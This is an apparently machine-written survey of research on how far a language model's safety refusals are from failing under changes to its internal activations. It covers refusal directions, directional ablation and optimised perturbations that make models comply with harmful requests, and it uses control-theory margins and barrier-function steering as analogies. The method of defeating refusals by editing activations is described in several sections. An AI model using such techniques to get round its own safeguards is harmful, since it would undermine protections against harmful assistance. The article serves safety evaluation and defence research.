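# Measuring how far a language model's refusals are from failing under changes to its internal activations

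## What it means for refusal to have a breaking point

Developers train chat models to refuse certain requests, such as those for help building a weapon. Evaluators usually check this training by sending the model harmful prompts and counting the refusals. Since about 2024, some researchers have instead altered the numbers the model computes internally before it refuses, searching for the smallest change that makes it comply. The size of that change is the margin by which the model refused. This work draws on interpretability research, which studies what neural networks compute internally, and on older studies of how little it takes to change an image classifier's label. It also borrows from control theory, where engineers use gain and phase margins to measure how much a feedback loop can change before it becomes unstable.

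Counting refusals does not measure this margin. Two models may refuse the same hundred prompts, but an evaluator who sees only the refusals cannot tell how close each model was to complying. Each refusal depends on thousands of continuous quantities inside the model, which may be far from the values at which the outcome would change in one model and just short of them in the other. Jiang, Gjølbye and colleagues (2026), in *When Behavioral Safety Evaluation Fails*, ask whether a model that refuses is robustly safe or "one small step from complying". They trained models that refused as reliably as their originals in ordinary tests but complied after a small change to the activations at one layer. This shows that such a difference can exist in a working model, but not how often it arises in models that weren't deliberately trained to have it.

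### From prompt to refusal

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and writes its answer one token at a time. For every token it holds a vector, a list of some thousands of numbers, which passes through a stack of layers (28 of them in Qwen-2.5-7B, for example). Each layer reads the vector and adds something to it. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, write one layer's work as two additions:

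x̃ = x + attention(x and the vectors of earlier tokens)

new x = x̃ + MLP(x̃)

Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and the MLP, a small network, works on one token's vector at a time. Every layer adds to the same running total, called the residual stream. Its value for one token at one layer is an activation, or hidden state. After the last layer, the model turns the final token's activation into a probability for each possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. So a change to an activation at layer 14 reaches all the later layers and, through attention, all the later tokens.

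A chat model's template places a few marker tokens after the user's request. At those tokens, the model has processed the whole request but has not begun to answer, so Arditi and colleagues looked for refusal there.

Safety training adjusts the model's weights, the stored numbers that define its layers, using examples of refusals or comparisons between better and worse answers. Steering adds a chosen vector to the activations while the model runs, without changing the weights, and later layers compute from the altered activations.

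### One direction, then several

Arditi and colleagues averaged a model's activations over 128 harmful instructions and over 128 harmless ones, then subtracted the harmless average from the harmful one. The resulting vector has become the standard estimate of a refusal direction. They computed a candidate vector for each layer and marker token and kept the one that worked best on a separate set of prompts. Adding this vector at one layer made models refuse harmless requests, including one for the health benefits of yoga. Removing the activations' component along it at every layer and token sharply reduced refusals on 100 harmful instructions. The pattern held in 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion weights.

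This was strong evidence that refusal depends on the direction, but it did not measure the margin. The strength of erasure can't be adjusted. It removes whatever component is present, everywhere at once, so the experiment does not show how much smaller an intervention could have been and still made refusal fail.

Later work kept the central result but added complications. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) searched for directions that control refusal using gradient descent, which improves a candidate in many small steps. They found sets of perpendicular directions that each control refusal, as does any mixture of them with non-negative weights. These mixtures form a cone. They also found that two perpendicular directions need not be independent. Later layers are non-linear, so erasing one direction can disturb how the model uses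 the other.

In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed separate directions for 11 categories of refusal, some about safety and others about requests that are incomplete or beyond the model's abilities. The cosine between two such directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular. Yet steering along any of them had nearly the same effect, increasing refusals of harmful and benign prompts together. By contrast, erasing the safety direction affected the categories differently. Safety refusals fell sharply, but the model still refused roughly 30 to 50 percent of the non-safety requests.

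*On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (Wang, Miehling and colleagues, 2026), the newest test, supports the same conclusion. It examined how many dimensions are needed to switch refusal on and off reliably. For safety refusals in two models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B, one dimension was enough, and different extraction methods gave different directions that worked about equally well. For refusals in general contexts, such as those caused by an instruction to decline everything, five dimensions were too few. Erasing five dimensions failed to stop these refusals in Llama, and in Qwen it changed them but also made the text incoherent.

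The overlap between refusal directions seems to depend partly on the prompts. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared refusals for lack of knowledge with refusals on safety grounds, using prompts matched in topic and wording, and found peak cosine similarities of 0.70 to 0.79 between their directions. That is well above the typical figure from Joad and colleagues, whose categories come from several datasets. Some of the apparent differences between refusal directions may therefore come from differences in topic.

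The direction that controls refusal may be separate from the one that represents harmfulness. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared activations at the last token of the user's request with those at the last token of the whole prompt, a few markers later. Activations at the earlier token grouped by whether the request was harmful, even when the model went on to accept it, while those at the later token grouped by whether the model refused. To test whether the two were distinct, they added a question to harmless requests asking whether the prompt could cause harm. Steering along the harmfulness direction flipped the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction generally left it at "No". *HARC* (2026), a paper on a new training method, also reports separable directions for harmfulness and refusal. A push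 that ends a refusal therefore need not change the model's representation of the request as harmful, and the two could have quite different margins.

The refusal direction also depends on how a model was trained. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) links the small number of refusal directions to repetitive openings among the refusals in the training data. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) trained the same base models by three different methods, and the resulting refusal directions differed from the original and from one another. Anyone comparing two models' margins along the refusal direction therefore has to estimate that direction separately in each model.

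### The latent margin

Take a prompt that the model refuses, and choose a layer and one or more token positions. Call the activation there h, and let the model continue from h + δ, where δ is a perturbation. The latent margin is the length of the shortest δ, among the perturbations allowed, that turns the refusal into compliance. (Some papers call the surrounding region in which refusal survives a basin, a word with a stricter meaning in mathematics.)

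Most of the disagreement is over which perturbations are allowed. If δ may point in any direction, the result is a worst-case margin. If it must lie along one chosen vector, such as the refusal direction, the result is a fixed-direction margin, which is never smaller than the worst-case margin. If the experimenter picks the direction at random, the result is a random margin.

A small example shows how far these can differ. Let the activation have just two numbers, h = (3, 4), and suppose the model refuses whenever w·h + b is positive, with w = (3, 4) and b = −5. Here the sum is 9 + 16 − 5 = 20, so the model refuses. The boundary is the line where the sum equals zero, and its distance from h is

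|w·h + b| / ‖w‖ = 20 / 5 = 4.

The shortest push is perpendicular to the line and ends at (0.6, 0.8). It has length 4 and h has length 5, so its relative size is 4/5, or 0.8. If only the first number can change, each unit of change moves the sum by 3, so reaching the boundary takes a change of 20/3, or about 6.7. The relative size rises to 1.33, even though the model and the prompt are the same. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2026), a paper on detecting malicious instructions hidden in a model's input, uses the same distance formula for a linear detector and calls the result a "latent robustness radius".

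More generally, a push at an angle θ to the shortest route must have length 4 / cos θ to reach the boundary, and at 90 degrees or more it never does. In two dimensions, a random push often needs to be only a little longer than the best one, but in thousands of dimensions nearly every random direction is close to perpendicular to the shortest route. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) showed in *Robustness of classifiers* that if the boundary is flat and the push can go either way along a random line in d dimensions, the distance to the boundary along that line is on the order of √d times the shortest distance. For an activation of 4,096 numbers, √d is 64. If the push can take the best direction within a random subspace of m dimensions, the factor falls to about √(d/m), which is 10 when m is one percent of d.

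The standard comparison in the field is a random control, which tests the model with random changes to its activations. A model that keeps refusing under random changes of some size may still stop refusing under a directed change many times smaller. Any flat boundary between refusing and complying produces such a gap by geometry alone, whether or not safety training worked well. The control rules out a layer that is sensitive to every change, but showing that a refusal is unusually fragile also requires measuring another model or another behaviour in the same way.

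### Choices that change the number

The margin depends on how the length of a perturbation is measured. Joad and colleagues steered Gemma-2-9B with a strength of 100 and Llama-3-8B with a strength of 2.5, but these raw figures are hard to compare because activations differ in scale between models. Activations also grow from layer to layer, so Nguyen and colleagues divide by the average activation length at each layer. Even a "percent of the activation" can refer to different measures, since Jiang and colleagues limit the total length of the perturbation in one test and the change to each number in another. In the example above, the margin is 4 when measured by ordinary length and 20/7, about 2.9, when measured by the largest change to any one number. The two measures can differ much more in high dimensions. With 2,500 numbers, a per-number limit allows a total length of up to 50 times that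 limit.

The choice of layer can matter as much. Gu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations*, applied random perturbations to one layer at a time on 100 harmful prompts. For the chat version of Qwen-2.5-7B, perturbing the most vulnerable layer gave a compliance rate of 45 percent. The rate was 89 percent when a prompt counted as broken if a perturbation at any layer succeeded, but this is a much looser test because each prompt has 28 chances to fail. Gu and colleagues describe the perturbations as minor, but they rescaled each one to the mean and standard deviation of the activation, which makes it exactly as long as the activation itself (a relative size of 1).

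The worst-case margin also depends on which token positions are perturbed. Jiang and colleagues optimised a perturbation separately at every position in the prompt, which allows far more freedom than perturbing a single marker token. More freedom can only shrink the worst-case margin. Findings from Zhao and colleagues suggest that neighbouring positions may carry different information, so moving the perturbation by a few tokens can change what it disturbs.

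Measuring a breaking point also requires a definition of compliance. Arditi and colleagues used two scores, one based on whether the answer contains stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" and one from a separate model that classifies the content as safe or unsafe. An answer can count as a non-refusal on the first score and as safe on the second, for instance if it is gibberish. Wang and colleagues count an intervention as successful only if the text stays coherent. Jiang and colleagues scored the same kind of output with a reward model and a trained judge. For perturbations in the last layers, the reward model's scores showed no loss of safety, but the judge still detected compliance.

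A margin is measured for a single prompt, so describing a whole model means combining the margins of many prompts. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) points out that the classical margin of a linear classifier is the smallest distance over all the data points, whereas its own measure of robustness is the average. The choice matters for refusal because a model with a large average margin may still barely refuse a few prompts, and those few are enough for an attacker.

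### Why a real model has no single margin

Fixing all these choices still does not settle the matter, because a language model's outcome is not a simple yes or no and the boundary between refusing and complying is not straight. The layers above the perturbed one are non-linear and bend the boundary, so the distance formula gives at best a local estimate. Fawzi and colleagues could extend their √d result to curved boundaries only if the curvature times the worst-case margin stays below a small constant divided by d, which is a strict requirement with thousands of dimensions. Their experiments suggest that image classifiers come close enough to meeting it, but those boundaries lie in pixel space, and the result does not automatically carry over to a language model's intermediate activations.

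Bending also means that pushing further in a good direction is not always more effective. Wollschläger and colleagues note that the model's output degenerates past some strength. The compliance rate along a given direction may therefore rise and then fall as the text breaks down. It may also never rise, in which case the fixed-direction margin does not exist.

A model usually samples its output at random, so the same perturbed activation can lead to a refusal on one run and to compliance on the next. Arditi and colleagues avoided this randomness by always taking the most probable next token, while Wang and colleagues sampled three answers to each prompt. Sampling leaves no sharp boundary between refusal and compliance, so the margin has to be defined by probability. One can plot the probability of compliance against the size of the perturbation and take the margin as the size at which the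 curve crosses a chosen level, such as one half.

If a search finds a perturbation of relative size 0.06 that makes the model comply, the worst-case margin is at most 0.06 for that layer, those positions and that judge. A search that finds nothing is much weaker evidence, since a better search might have succeeded. Published worst-case margins from such searches are therefore upper bounds, and a weak search can make a model look more robust than it is.

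## Gain and phase margins and what they can measure in a language model

Control engineers have long measured something much like the latent margin. Before an autopilot flies, they calculate or simulate how much they can strengthen or delay its corrections before the aircraft starts to oscillate. Pushing an activation until refusal fails is a similar test. But the engineers measure a property of a feedback loop, and a model that is refusing a prompt may not contain one.

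### The two classical margins

A feedback loop connects a system, called the plant, to a controller that measures the plant's output and acts to bring it closer to a target. Suppose both are linear. If we cut the loop at one point and feed in a sine wave, the wave passes through the controller and the plant and reaches the other side of the cut with the same frequency but a different height and timing. The gain at that frequency is the ratio of the output wave's height to the input wave's. The phase lag is the delay between them, measured in degrees, with 360 to a full cycle. The loop transfer function L gives both for every frequency. Seiler, Packard and Gahinet (2020), in *An Introduction to Disk Margins*, write it as L = PK, the plant's response multiplied by the controller's.

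The controller subtracts the returning signal. A wave that returns 180 degrees late is inverted, so subtracting it reinforces the original. If it also returns with its original amplitude, the oscillation sustains itself, and L = −1 at that frequency. Both margins measure how far the loop is from this condition. The gain margin is the factor by which L can grow before some frequency meets it. Some plants are unstable without feedback, so their loops also have a lower limit on gain. The phase margin is the extra lag the loop can take before meeting the condition, measured at the frequency where the magnitude of L is 1.

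Typical requirements are a gain margin of a factor of two (6 decibels) and a phase margin of 45 degrees. Aviation regulators commonly write their robustness rules in terms of these margins. According to *Stability Margins of Neural Network Controllers* (2024), this has kept neural networks out of some safety-critical controllers.

Engineers can measure the margins without a formula for L. *A Domain-Knowledge-Aided Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach for Flight Control Design* (2019) put an adjustable gain in front of a learned autopilot's actuator and raised it until the simulated loop went unstable. It then did the same with a time delay, and converted the delay to degrees by multiplying it by 360 and by the frequency of the oscillation. Such experiments matter most for non-linear systems, whose margins are hard to calculate, as *Robust Model-free Reinforcement Learning with Multi-objective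 Bayesian Optimization* (2019) points out. A language model is non-linear, so its margins are hard to calculate even when its weights are public.

### A loop small enough to work by hand

Let x(k) be a deviation from some target at step k, and let the controller subtract K times the deviation it measures:

x(k+1) = 0.9x(k) − Kx(k)

With K = 0.5, each step multiplies the deviation by 0.4, so it falls from 1 to 0.4 to 0.16 and so on. The deviation shrinks toward zero for any K that keeps 0.9 − K between −1 and 1. At K = 1.9 the multiplier is −1, so the deviation changes sign at every step without shrinking. The gain margin at K = 0.5 is therefore 1.9 / 0.5 = 3.8. Reducing K to zero does not cause instability, because this plant settles without feedback.

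Now let the controller work from a measurement that is one step old:

x(k+1) = 0.9x(k) − Kx(k−1)

Substituting x(k) = zᵏ gives z² − 0.9z + K = 0. The deviation decays to zero when both roots have magnitude below 1. For K above about 0.2, the roots are a complex pair with magnitude √K, so the deviation decays only if K is below 1. One step of delay therefore reduces the gain margin from 3.8 to 2.

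The phase margin explains why. In the loop without delay, L = K / (e^{iω} − 0.9), where ω is the angle by which the wave advances in one step. With K = 0.5, the gain equals 1 when 1.81 − 1.8 cos ω = 0.25, which gives ω ≈ 29.9 degrees. At that frequency the loop already lags by 93.8 degrees, so the phase margin is the 86.2 degrees left before the lag reaches 180. Each step of delay adds 29.9 degrees of lag.

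| Steps of delay | Limit on K | Gain margin at K = 0.5 | Phase margin at K = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.90 | 3.8 | 86° |
| 1 | 1.00 | 2.0 | 56° |
| 2 | 0.65 | 1.3 | 26° |
| 3 | 0.49 | 0.97 | −4° |

The third step of delay makes the loop unstable, even though the plant and the strength of the correction are unchanged. This happens because each late correction leaves an error that the next late correction makes worse.

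### What carries over to a refusal

In a single forward pass, activations go from the first layer to the last, and no later layer feeds back into an earlier one, so there is no returning signal to subtract and no L to calculate. Generation does form a loop, since each chosen token becomes part of the next input, but that loop includes a choice among discrete tokens, and the linear definition of L does not apply to that choice.

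No published study appears to report a gain margin or a phase margin for refusal, and such a measurement may still be a long way off. *False Fixed Points* (2025), a paper on overconfident errors, defines a stability index for linear loops whose equations are known, but leaves measuring the version for a language model's hidden states to future work.

The two-number example from the background section has analogues of both margins. In that example, h = (3, 4), w = (3, 4), and the model refuses while w·h − 5 is positive. Here w·h is 25, and the refusal ends when it drops to 5. The analogue of a gain margin is how much the component of h along w can be scaled before the model complies. It can shrink fivefold or grow without limit. The analogue of a phase margin, at least in its units, is the angle h can turn through before the model complies, if its length stays fixed. Since h starts out pointing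 along w, w·h becomes 25 cos θ after a turn of θ, which reaches 5 at θ = 78.5 degrees.

Neither number measures how close the refusal is to failing as well as plain distance does. Shrinking h to the boundary moves it by 4, the shortest possible route, while turning it there moves it by 6.3. Both analogues also depend on where the zero of activation space lies. If the boundary passed through zero, no amount of shrinking would reach it and the turn would always be 90 degrees, however close the boundary was. And in a real model, h rarely points straight along a refusal direction. Suppose the component along the direction is a fifth of the activation's length and refusal fails when that component halves. The shrink factor is then 2, which seems like a comfortable margin, but a turn of less than 6 degrees is enough to make refusal fail.

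A gain-like test of refusal would have to scale one component of an activation and leave the rest unchanged. Scaling the whole activation has a different effect, because a transformer normalises each activation before passing it to a layer, which removes its overall length, but then adds the layer's output to the unnormalised vector. Shrinking that vector therefore mostly increases the later layers' relative contribution.

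The turning angle compares the directions of two vectors at the same moment, whereas a phase lag measures how late a repeating signal returns at a given frequency. Both are given in degrees, but they combine differently. Delays add up, so three steps produce a lag of three times 29.9 degrees, while two turns of an activation may add, cancel or be unrelated, depending on the planes in which they happen. Too much turning changes a single decision rather than producing the growing oscillation that results from too much lag. Turning is still a useful probe, and research on activation plateaus uses it to find the angle at which later layers begin to respond.

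Real phase lag appears when a language model is part of a physical control system. *Large Language Models in the Loop* (2026), a survey, describes designs in which the model resets a controller's parameters every few seconds or minutes while the controller runs at millisecond rates. Because the model takes time to answer, its settings are based on old measurements, as in the delayed loop above. If the inner loop tolerates bounded errors and the model's errors are bounded, the system stays within some distance of its target, and that distance grows with the errors and with the time between the model's answers. This analysis covers the machine and its controller, so a model that keeps the machine stable could still stop refusing harmful requests after a small change to its activations.

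### Steering as a feedback loop

Feedback can also be added to the model from outside. *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (Nguyen, Vu and colleagues, 2025) treats the layers as time steps. It defines the error at layer k as the average activation on prompts with the desired behaviour minus the average on prompts without it, which is the same difference of means that gives a refusal direction. Most steering adds a multiple of that difference. On this view, that is proportional control, because the correction is a constant Kp times the error.

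The average error then follows a rule much like the toy loop's. Shrunk to a single number, it is

e(k+1) = A(1 − Kp)e(k) + w

where A says how strongly a layer passes on a small change and w is a disturbance, which includes the differences between individual prompts. Take A = 1.2, a made-up value at which the error would grow if left alone. With Kp = 0.5 the multiplier is 0.6 and the loop is stable. It stays stable for Kp between about 0.17 and 1.83, so this steering loop has a gain margin in both directions. The general result is that proportional steering has input-to-state stability for a suitable range of Kp, which means that bounded disturbances produce bounded errors.

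Bounded does not mean zero. If w is constant, the error settles at w / (1 − 0.6), or 2.5 times w. Control engineers call this leftover a steady-state error, and their standard cure is an integral term, which adds up past errors and keeps pushing until none is left. Since that tends to overshoot, they add a derivative term that reacts to how fast the error is changing. PID Steering uses all three:

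u(k) = Kp e(k) + Ki (sum of earlier errors) + Kd (e(k) − e(k−1))

With the integral term included, the proof requires q + Mh < 1, where M bounds how much any layer can stretch the error, q bounds the stretch that remains after the proportional correction, and h is the size of the integral gain. In the one-number example, q is 0.6 and M is 1.2, so h must stay below a third. Lowering Kp to 0.2 raises q to 0.96, and h must then stay below about 0.03. Because the gains limit one another, Nguyen, Vu and colleagues list their "one-gain-at-a-time" tuning as a limitation, since it may miss better combinations and whole regions of workable ones.

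The predicted pattern appeared in tests of the three kinds of controller on an untrained 150-layer model and on Qwen2.5-3B. The proportional controller's error levelled off above zero, adding the integral term removed the remaining error but caused overshoot, and adding the derivative term reduced the overshoot. The practical gain is less clear. PID Steering cut Gemma-2-2B's rate of toxic text from 4.17 percent to 0.51 percent, but the best earlier method reached 0.68 percent, and the difference is smaller than the reported variation across runs.

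It is also doubtful that PID Steering uses feedback while the model is running. Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026), in *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*, object that it computes its steering vectors in advance from the training prompts. These vectors do not change when a new prompt produces an unexpected activation, so the loop is effectively open. Their method measures the current activation's component along a feature direction at every layer, compares it with a target, and scales the correction by the difference. They plan the corrections by approximating each layer as a matrix, which works because a layer responds to small changes in much the same way at different activations.

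Stability describes long-run behavior, but even true feedback across layers runs for only a few dozen steps. In a 28-layer model, a stable multiplier of 0.95 per layer leaves 24 percent of an initial error at the end, while an unstable multiplier of 1.05 makes the error only about four times as large. The model's answer doesn't change abruptly as the multiplier passes 1, so a gain margin measured across layers would be a poor indicator of whether the model refused.

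Feedback applied token by token can act over many steps. *Right Token, Right Time* (Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues, 2026) keeps the steering strength fixed and uses feedback to decide which tokens to steer. At each token, a gate measures how far the activation falls short of the desired alignment with a steering direction. The probability of steering rises with the current shortfall (gain κp) and with a running average of recent shortfalls (gain κi).

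Their stability proof concerns the matrix that carries these two quantities from one token to the next. The quantities settle, on average, if the matrix's spectral radius is below 1. The spectral radius is the size of its largest eigenvalue, and in the undelayed toy loop it is just the size of 0.9 − K. To turn this into limits on the gains, the proof assumes that alignment responds linearly: a fraction φ carries over from one token to the next, and each steered token adds g. If β is the weight of the newest error in the running average and a = φ − gκp, then a sufficient condition is

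0 ≤ a < 1 and 0 ≤ gκi < (2 − β)(1 + a) / β

Suppose, for illustration, that φ = 0.8, g = 0.5, κp = 0.4 and β = 0.2. Then a is 0.6, the second limit is 14.4, and κi can be anything up to 28.8. A gate running at κi = 0.4 would therefore appear to have a gain margin of 72. But a probability can't leave the range from 0 to 1. With κi near 28.8, an average shortfall of 0.035 standard deviations would push the probability from one end of that range to the other, and the linear model would have stopped describing the gate long before κi got that high. Eshraghi and colleagues say that their guarantee covers only the linear approximation, where the probability stays strictly between 0 and 1. They also show that the running average reduces the steady-state error without removing it, because it forgets old errors.

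The condition has another gap. *False Fixed Points* notes, about feedback loops in general, that a loop can be stable by its eigenvalues and still amplify a disturbance for a while. For example, a matrix with rows (0.5, 10) and (0, 0.5) has both eigenvalues equal to 0.5, but it turns the disturbance (0, 1) into (10, 0.5) at the first step. The disturbance later fades, but by then the model may have started to comply and produced the harmful text.

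The gate worked well in tests on toxicity and on eliciting fear or sadness. When it could steer only a small share of tokens, it shifted the output two to three times as far as steering the same number of tokens at random. The experiments did not include refusal. If someone built such a loop to maintain a model's refusals, its gain margin would measure how far the model's response to steering could change before the controller stopped working properly. That would be useful for evaluating the defence, but the controller would not change the unsteered model's latent margin.

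A system can also lose safety without losing stability, or the reverse. *Stability Margins of CBF-QP Safety Filters* (Mousavi, Mestres and Ames, 2026) studies a filter that changes an ordinary controller's command only when the command would break a safety condition, and then as little as possible. It calculates exact gain, phase and delay margins for linear systems with one safety limit. Making the correction stronger never breaks the safety limit, but it may make the system unstable. Making it even slightly weaker violates the safety condition wherever the filter is active, though the system may remain stable. A steering loop could likewise settle into a stable state in which the language model complies with requests it should refuse.

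### Changing several things at once

The satellite is the standard warning about margins in control textbooks, and Seiler and colleagues work through it. A controller steadies a spinning satellite through two inputs. Multiply the gain of the first input by f₁ and that of the second by f₂. The loop is stable when both f₁ + f₂ and the following quantity are positive:

f₁f₂ + 100(1 − f₁)(1 − f₂)

If only the first input changes, f₂ is 1, the second term vanishes, and the loop is stable for every positive f₁. The same holds for the second input. Testing one channel at a time therefore gives an infinite upper gain margin, and the phase margin is 90 degrees. But if both gains are off by ten percent in opposite directions, with f₁ = 0.9 and f₂ = 1.1, the quantity becomes 0.99 − 1 = −0.01 and the satellite is unstable.

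The same can happen within one channel if gain and phase change together. Seiler and colleagues give an example loop with a gain margin of 3.6 and a phase margin of 29.1 degrees, but raising the gain by 23 percent while adding about 23 degrees of lag is enough to destabilise it.

Disk margins handle this by letting gain and phase change together. The single factor can be any complex number in a disk around 1, and the margin measures how large the disk can grow before some point in it makes the loop unstable. For the loop just described, the disk guarantees stability only for gain factors between 0.63 and 1.59, far short of 3.6, but it also covers combined changes in gain and phase. With several channels, each channel's factor varies independently within the same disk. For the satellite, the guaranteed range is only 0.905 to 1.105, which correctly shows how fragile it is.

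Refusal experiments that test one direction, one layer or one token position at a time can also overstate the margin. If the boundary is flat, the best single coordinate in d dimensions overstates the true margin by at most a factor of √d. In the two-number example, the shorter of the two single-number pushes has length 5, against 4 for the best mixture. The satellite's stability boundary is curved, so this limit doesn't apply. Its separate margins are infinite, but its joint margin is about a tenth. Refusal directions can interact too, as Wollschläger and colleagues found, so a model that withstands each direction separately could still fail under a small mixture of them.

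Computing a disk margin requires the loop transfer function L, which a forward pass doesn't have. Researchers can still test joint changes to a model's activations, and an optimised search over many positions and directions already does this.

The small-gain theorem, which George Zames proved in 1966, requires less information and applies to non-linear systems. It guarantees that a loop of two stable systems is stable if the product of their maximum amplifications is below 1. This condition is conservative. In the toy loop, the plant can amplify a steady input tenfold, so the theorem guarantees stability only for K below 0.1, although the true limit without delay is 1.9. But the guarantee holds for any delay and any controller, linear or not, with an amplification below 0.1. The condition for PID Steering, q + Mh < 1, is also conservative because it adds up worst cases and ignores the chance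 that they cancel. Bounds of this kind are easy to state for a deep network, but they are often too loose to be useful.

### Is control theory the right framework?

Some researchers want to use control theory for much more than gain and phase margins. In *Out of Control*, Perrier (2025) argues that control theory should be central to AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. According to Perrier, alignment research mostly consists of observations about particular models, which are hard to compare and harder to generalise, whereas other technologies are certified with state equations, error bounds and stability proofs. Perrier also proposes a ten-layer "Alignment Control Stack", running from hardware through training and behaviour to governance, so that researchers can say where an intervention acts and how it might interfere with others.

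The complaint about comparison fits research on refusal well, since control engineers would have settled on one definition of the margin first. Whether the mathematics of control engineering would help is less clear. Perrier's worked example treats a model's safety score as a weighted sum of its parameters plus random noise, with known coefficients, so standard methods yield an optimal controller. Refusal is harder because nobody knows the coefficients and the relation is not a weighted sum.

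Perrier responds to the objection that language models are too large and too non-linear for control theory, and that even a correct formulation would be impossible to compute. Perrier argues that robust and stochastic control exist to handle uncertain systems, and that approximate models can still give useful bounds. This is true in engineering practice, but a robust guarantee always starts from a stated limit on how wrong the approximate model can be. Flight engineers get that limit from wind tunnels and test flights. The layer-by-layer approximations in Skifstad and colleagues, for example, give local evidence about how a language model responds to a perturbed activation, but no limit is known to hold for every prompt.

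Some researchers would rather understand a model's circuits than control it from outside. Perrier replies that the two approaches complement each other, since knowledge of the circuits makes a better model to control. Others prefer trial and gradual deployment, and Perrier replies that trials need a principled rule for when and how to adapt. Neither reply shows that control theory would have prevented a failure that current methods allow, and the position paper reports no experiment that could show this.

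Another argument for control theory concerns models that keep learning after release or help to train their successors. Even if the first version behaves well, small errors would build up over many rounds of change, and no initial training could be precise enough to prevent this. Feedback removes the need for such precision. Spacecraft reach distant planets because controllers correct their course on the way, and simple controllers often manage systems far more complicated than themselves. Feedback control of AI would require sensors (evaluations and interpretability tools), actuators (further training or steering), a target, and corrections that arrive faster than the errors build up.

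Here the classical margins would apply literally, because each round of training feeds into the next. A latent margin could be one of the sensors. Suppose developers measured it after every round and corrected half of any shortfall, in a system that behaved like the toy loop. The shortfall would die out quickly if the measurements were up to date, but if they were three rounds old, the same corrections would make the margin swing above and below its target by growing amounts. Supporters of the idea can reply that training, unlike an aircraft in flight, can be paused until the evaluation is finished.

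Pausing does not help if the measurement is wrong. Training changes a model in whatever way improves its score, whereas a spacecraft does not behave differently because someone is tracking it. Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. Perrier replies that this threatens every method based on optimisation, and that control theory at least has tools for the worst case. In control engineering, Seiler and colleagues warn that automated design can improve a loop's gain margin and phase margin while making the loop less robust when both gain and phase change at once. Retraining a model until its measured latent margin looks wide carries the same risk.

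## Guarantees from Lyapunov and barrier functions

Gain and phase margins describe linear loops. For non-linear systems, control engineers often use a method that the mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov introduced in 1892. With it, they can prove how a system behaves from every starting point in a region. In 2026 several groups adapted this method and others derived from it to language models. Their guarantees concern classifiers' scores, simplified transformers or small edits to a user's messages, and none gives a latent margin.

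### Proving stability without solving the equations

An equilibrium is a state that a system keeps if nothing disturbs it. The equilibrium is stable in Lyapunov's sense if the system stays within any chosen distance of it, provided the system starts close enough. It is asymptotically stable if the system also returns to it. For a marble in a frictionless bowl, the bottom is stable but not asymptotically stable, because a displaced marble rolls back and forth forever. Friction makes the bottom asymptotically stable, because the marble eventually comes to rest there.

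The MIT course notes *Underactuated Robotics* (Tedrake, 2024) introduce Lyapunov functions using a pendulum with friction. No convenient formula gives the pendulum's angle over time, but its energy falls whenever it moves, so it must eventually come to rest. A Lyapunov function V generalizes the idea of energy to other systems. It is zero at the equilibrium, positive at other states near it, and falls along every path. How fast V changes depends only on the current state, so one can check that it falls without calculating any path.

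Tedrake's simplest example is the system dx/dt = −x + x³, which has an equilibrium at zero. With V = x²/2,

dV/dt = x(−x + x³) = −x² + x⁴

This is negative for every nonzero x between −1 and 1, so the system returns to zero from every starting point in that interval. The interval is the region of attraction, or the basin in the strict sense.

A simulation can only test some of these starting points, and only for a limited time. If we start the system at 0.99 and again at 1.01, the two states are at about 0.97 and 1.03 after half a unit of time, and both look harmless. The first then settles at zero, but the second grows to infinity before time 2. Someone who stopped the simulation early could miss this difference, whereas the Lyapunov argument covers every start in the interval and all later times.

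The proof still applies only to the equation it assumes. If the coefficient of x³ could be anything from 0.75 to 1.5, the same V would guarantee a return only from within about 0.82 of zero. Finding V is also hard because no general method exists. Checking its sign conditions at every state of a complicated system is hard too, and checking them only at sampled states gives up the advantage over simulation.

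Input-to-state stability, which proportional steering has for suitable gains, extends Lyapunov stability to systems under continuing disturbance. But for a model to refuse a prompt, its activations only have to stay out of harmful regions as they pass through a few dozen layers and the model writes its answer. They do not have to settle near any particular state.

### Barrier functions

Barrier functions deal with that problem. In *Control Barrier Functions*, Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019) describe a safe set using a score h (from here on, h no longer means an activation) that is zero or positive inside the set and negative outside. The set is forward invariant if no path that starts inside ever leaves. In the 1940s Mitio Nagumo showed that, under mild conditions, this holds exactly when h is not falling at any point on the boundary.

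A controller that acts only at the boundary gets no warning, so later researchers looked for a condition that applies throughout the set. Some borrowed Lyapunov's and required that h never fall at all. That is safe but far too strict. If h is a car's distance from a wall, a car 100 metres away could never drive any closer. The modern condition is looser:

dh/dt ≥ −r·h

where r is a positive constant. (Ames and colleagues allow more general functions of h on the right.) With r = 0.5 per second, the car may approach at up to 50 metres per second from 100 metres away, but at only 1 metre per second from 2 metres away, and at the wall it must have stopped.

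Safety filters like the one Mousavi and colleagues study change another controller's commands only as much as this condition requires. Two metres from the wall, for example, the filter slows a commanded approach of 3 metres per second to 1 metre per second. The filter also brings the system back if a disturbance pushes it out of the safe set, because h is then negative and the condition forces h to rise.

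An engineer can write down h for a car, but nobody has a formula for harmful text, so in *BarrierSteer*, Tran, Verma and colleagues (2026) learned the score from examples. They collected activations at layer 20 while four chat models produced safe and unsafe responses, then trained small networks to give positive scores to the safe ones and negative scores to the unsafe ones. The labels were coarse because every token of an unsafe response counted as unsafe, even an innocuous first word. During generation, the method checks the score at each token. If the barrier condition fails, it makes the smallest correction that satisfies the condition in a one-step approximation.

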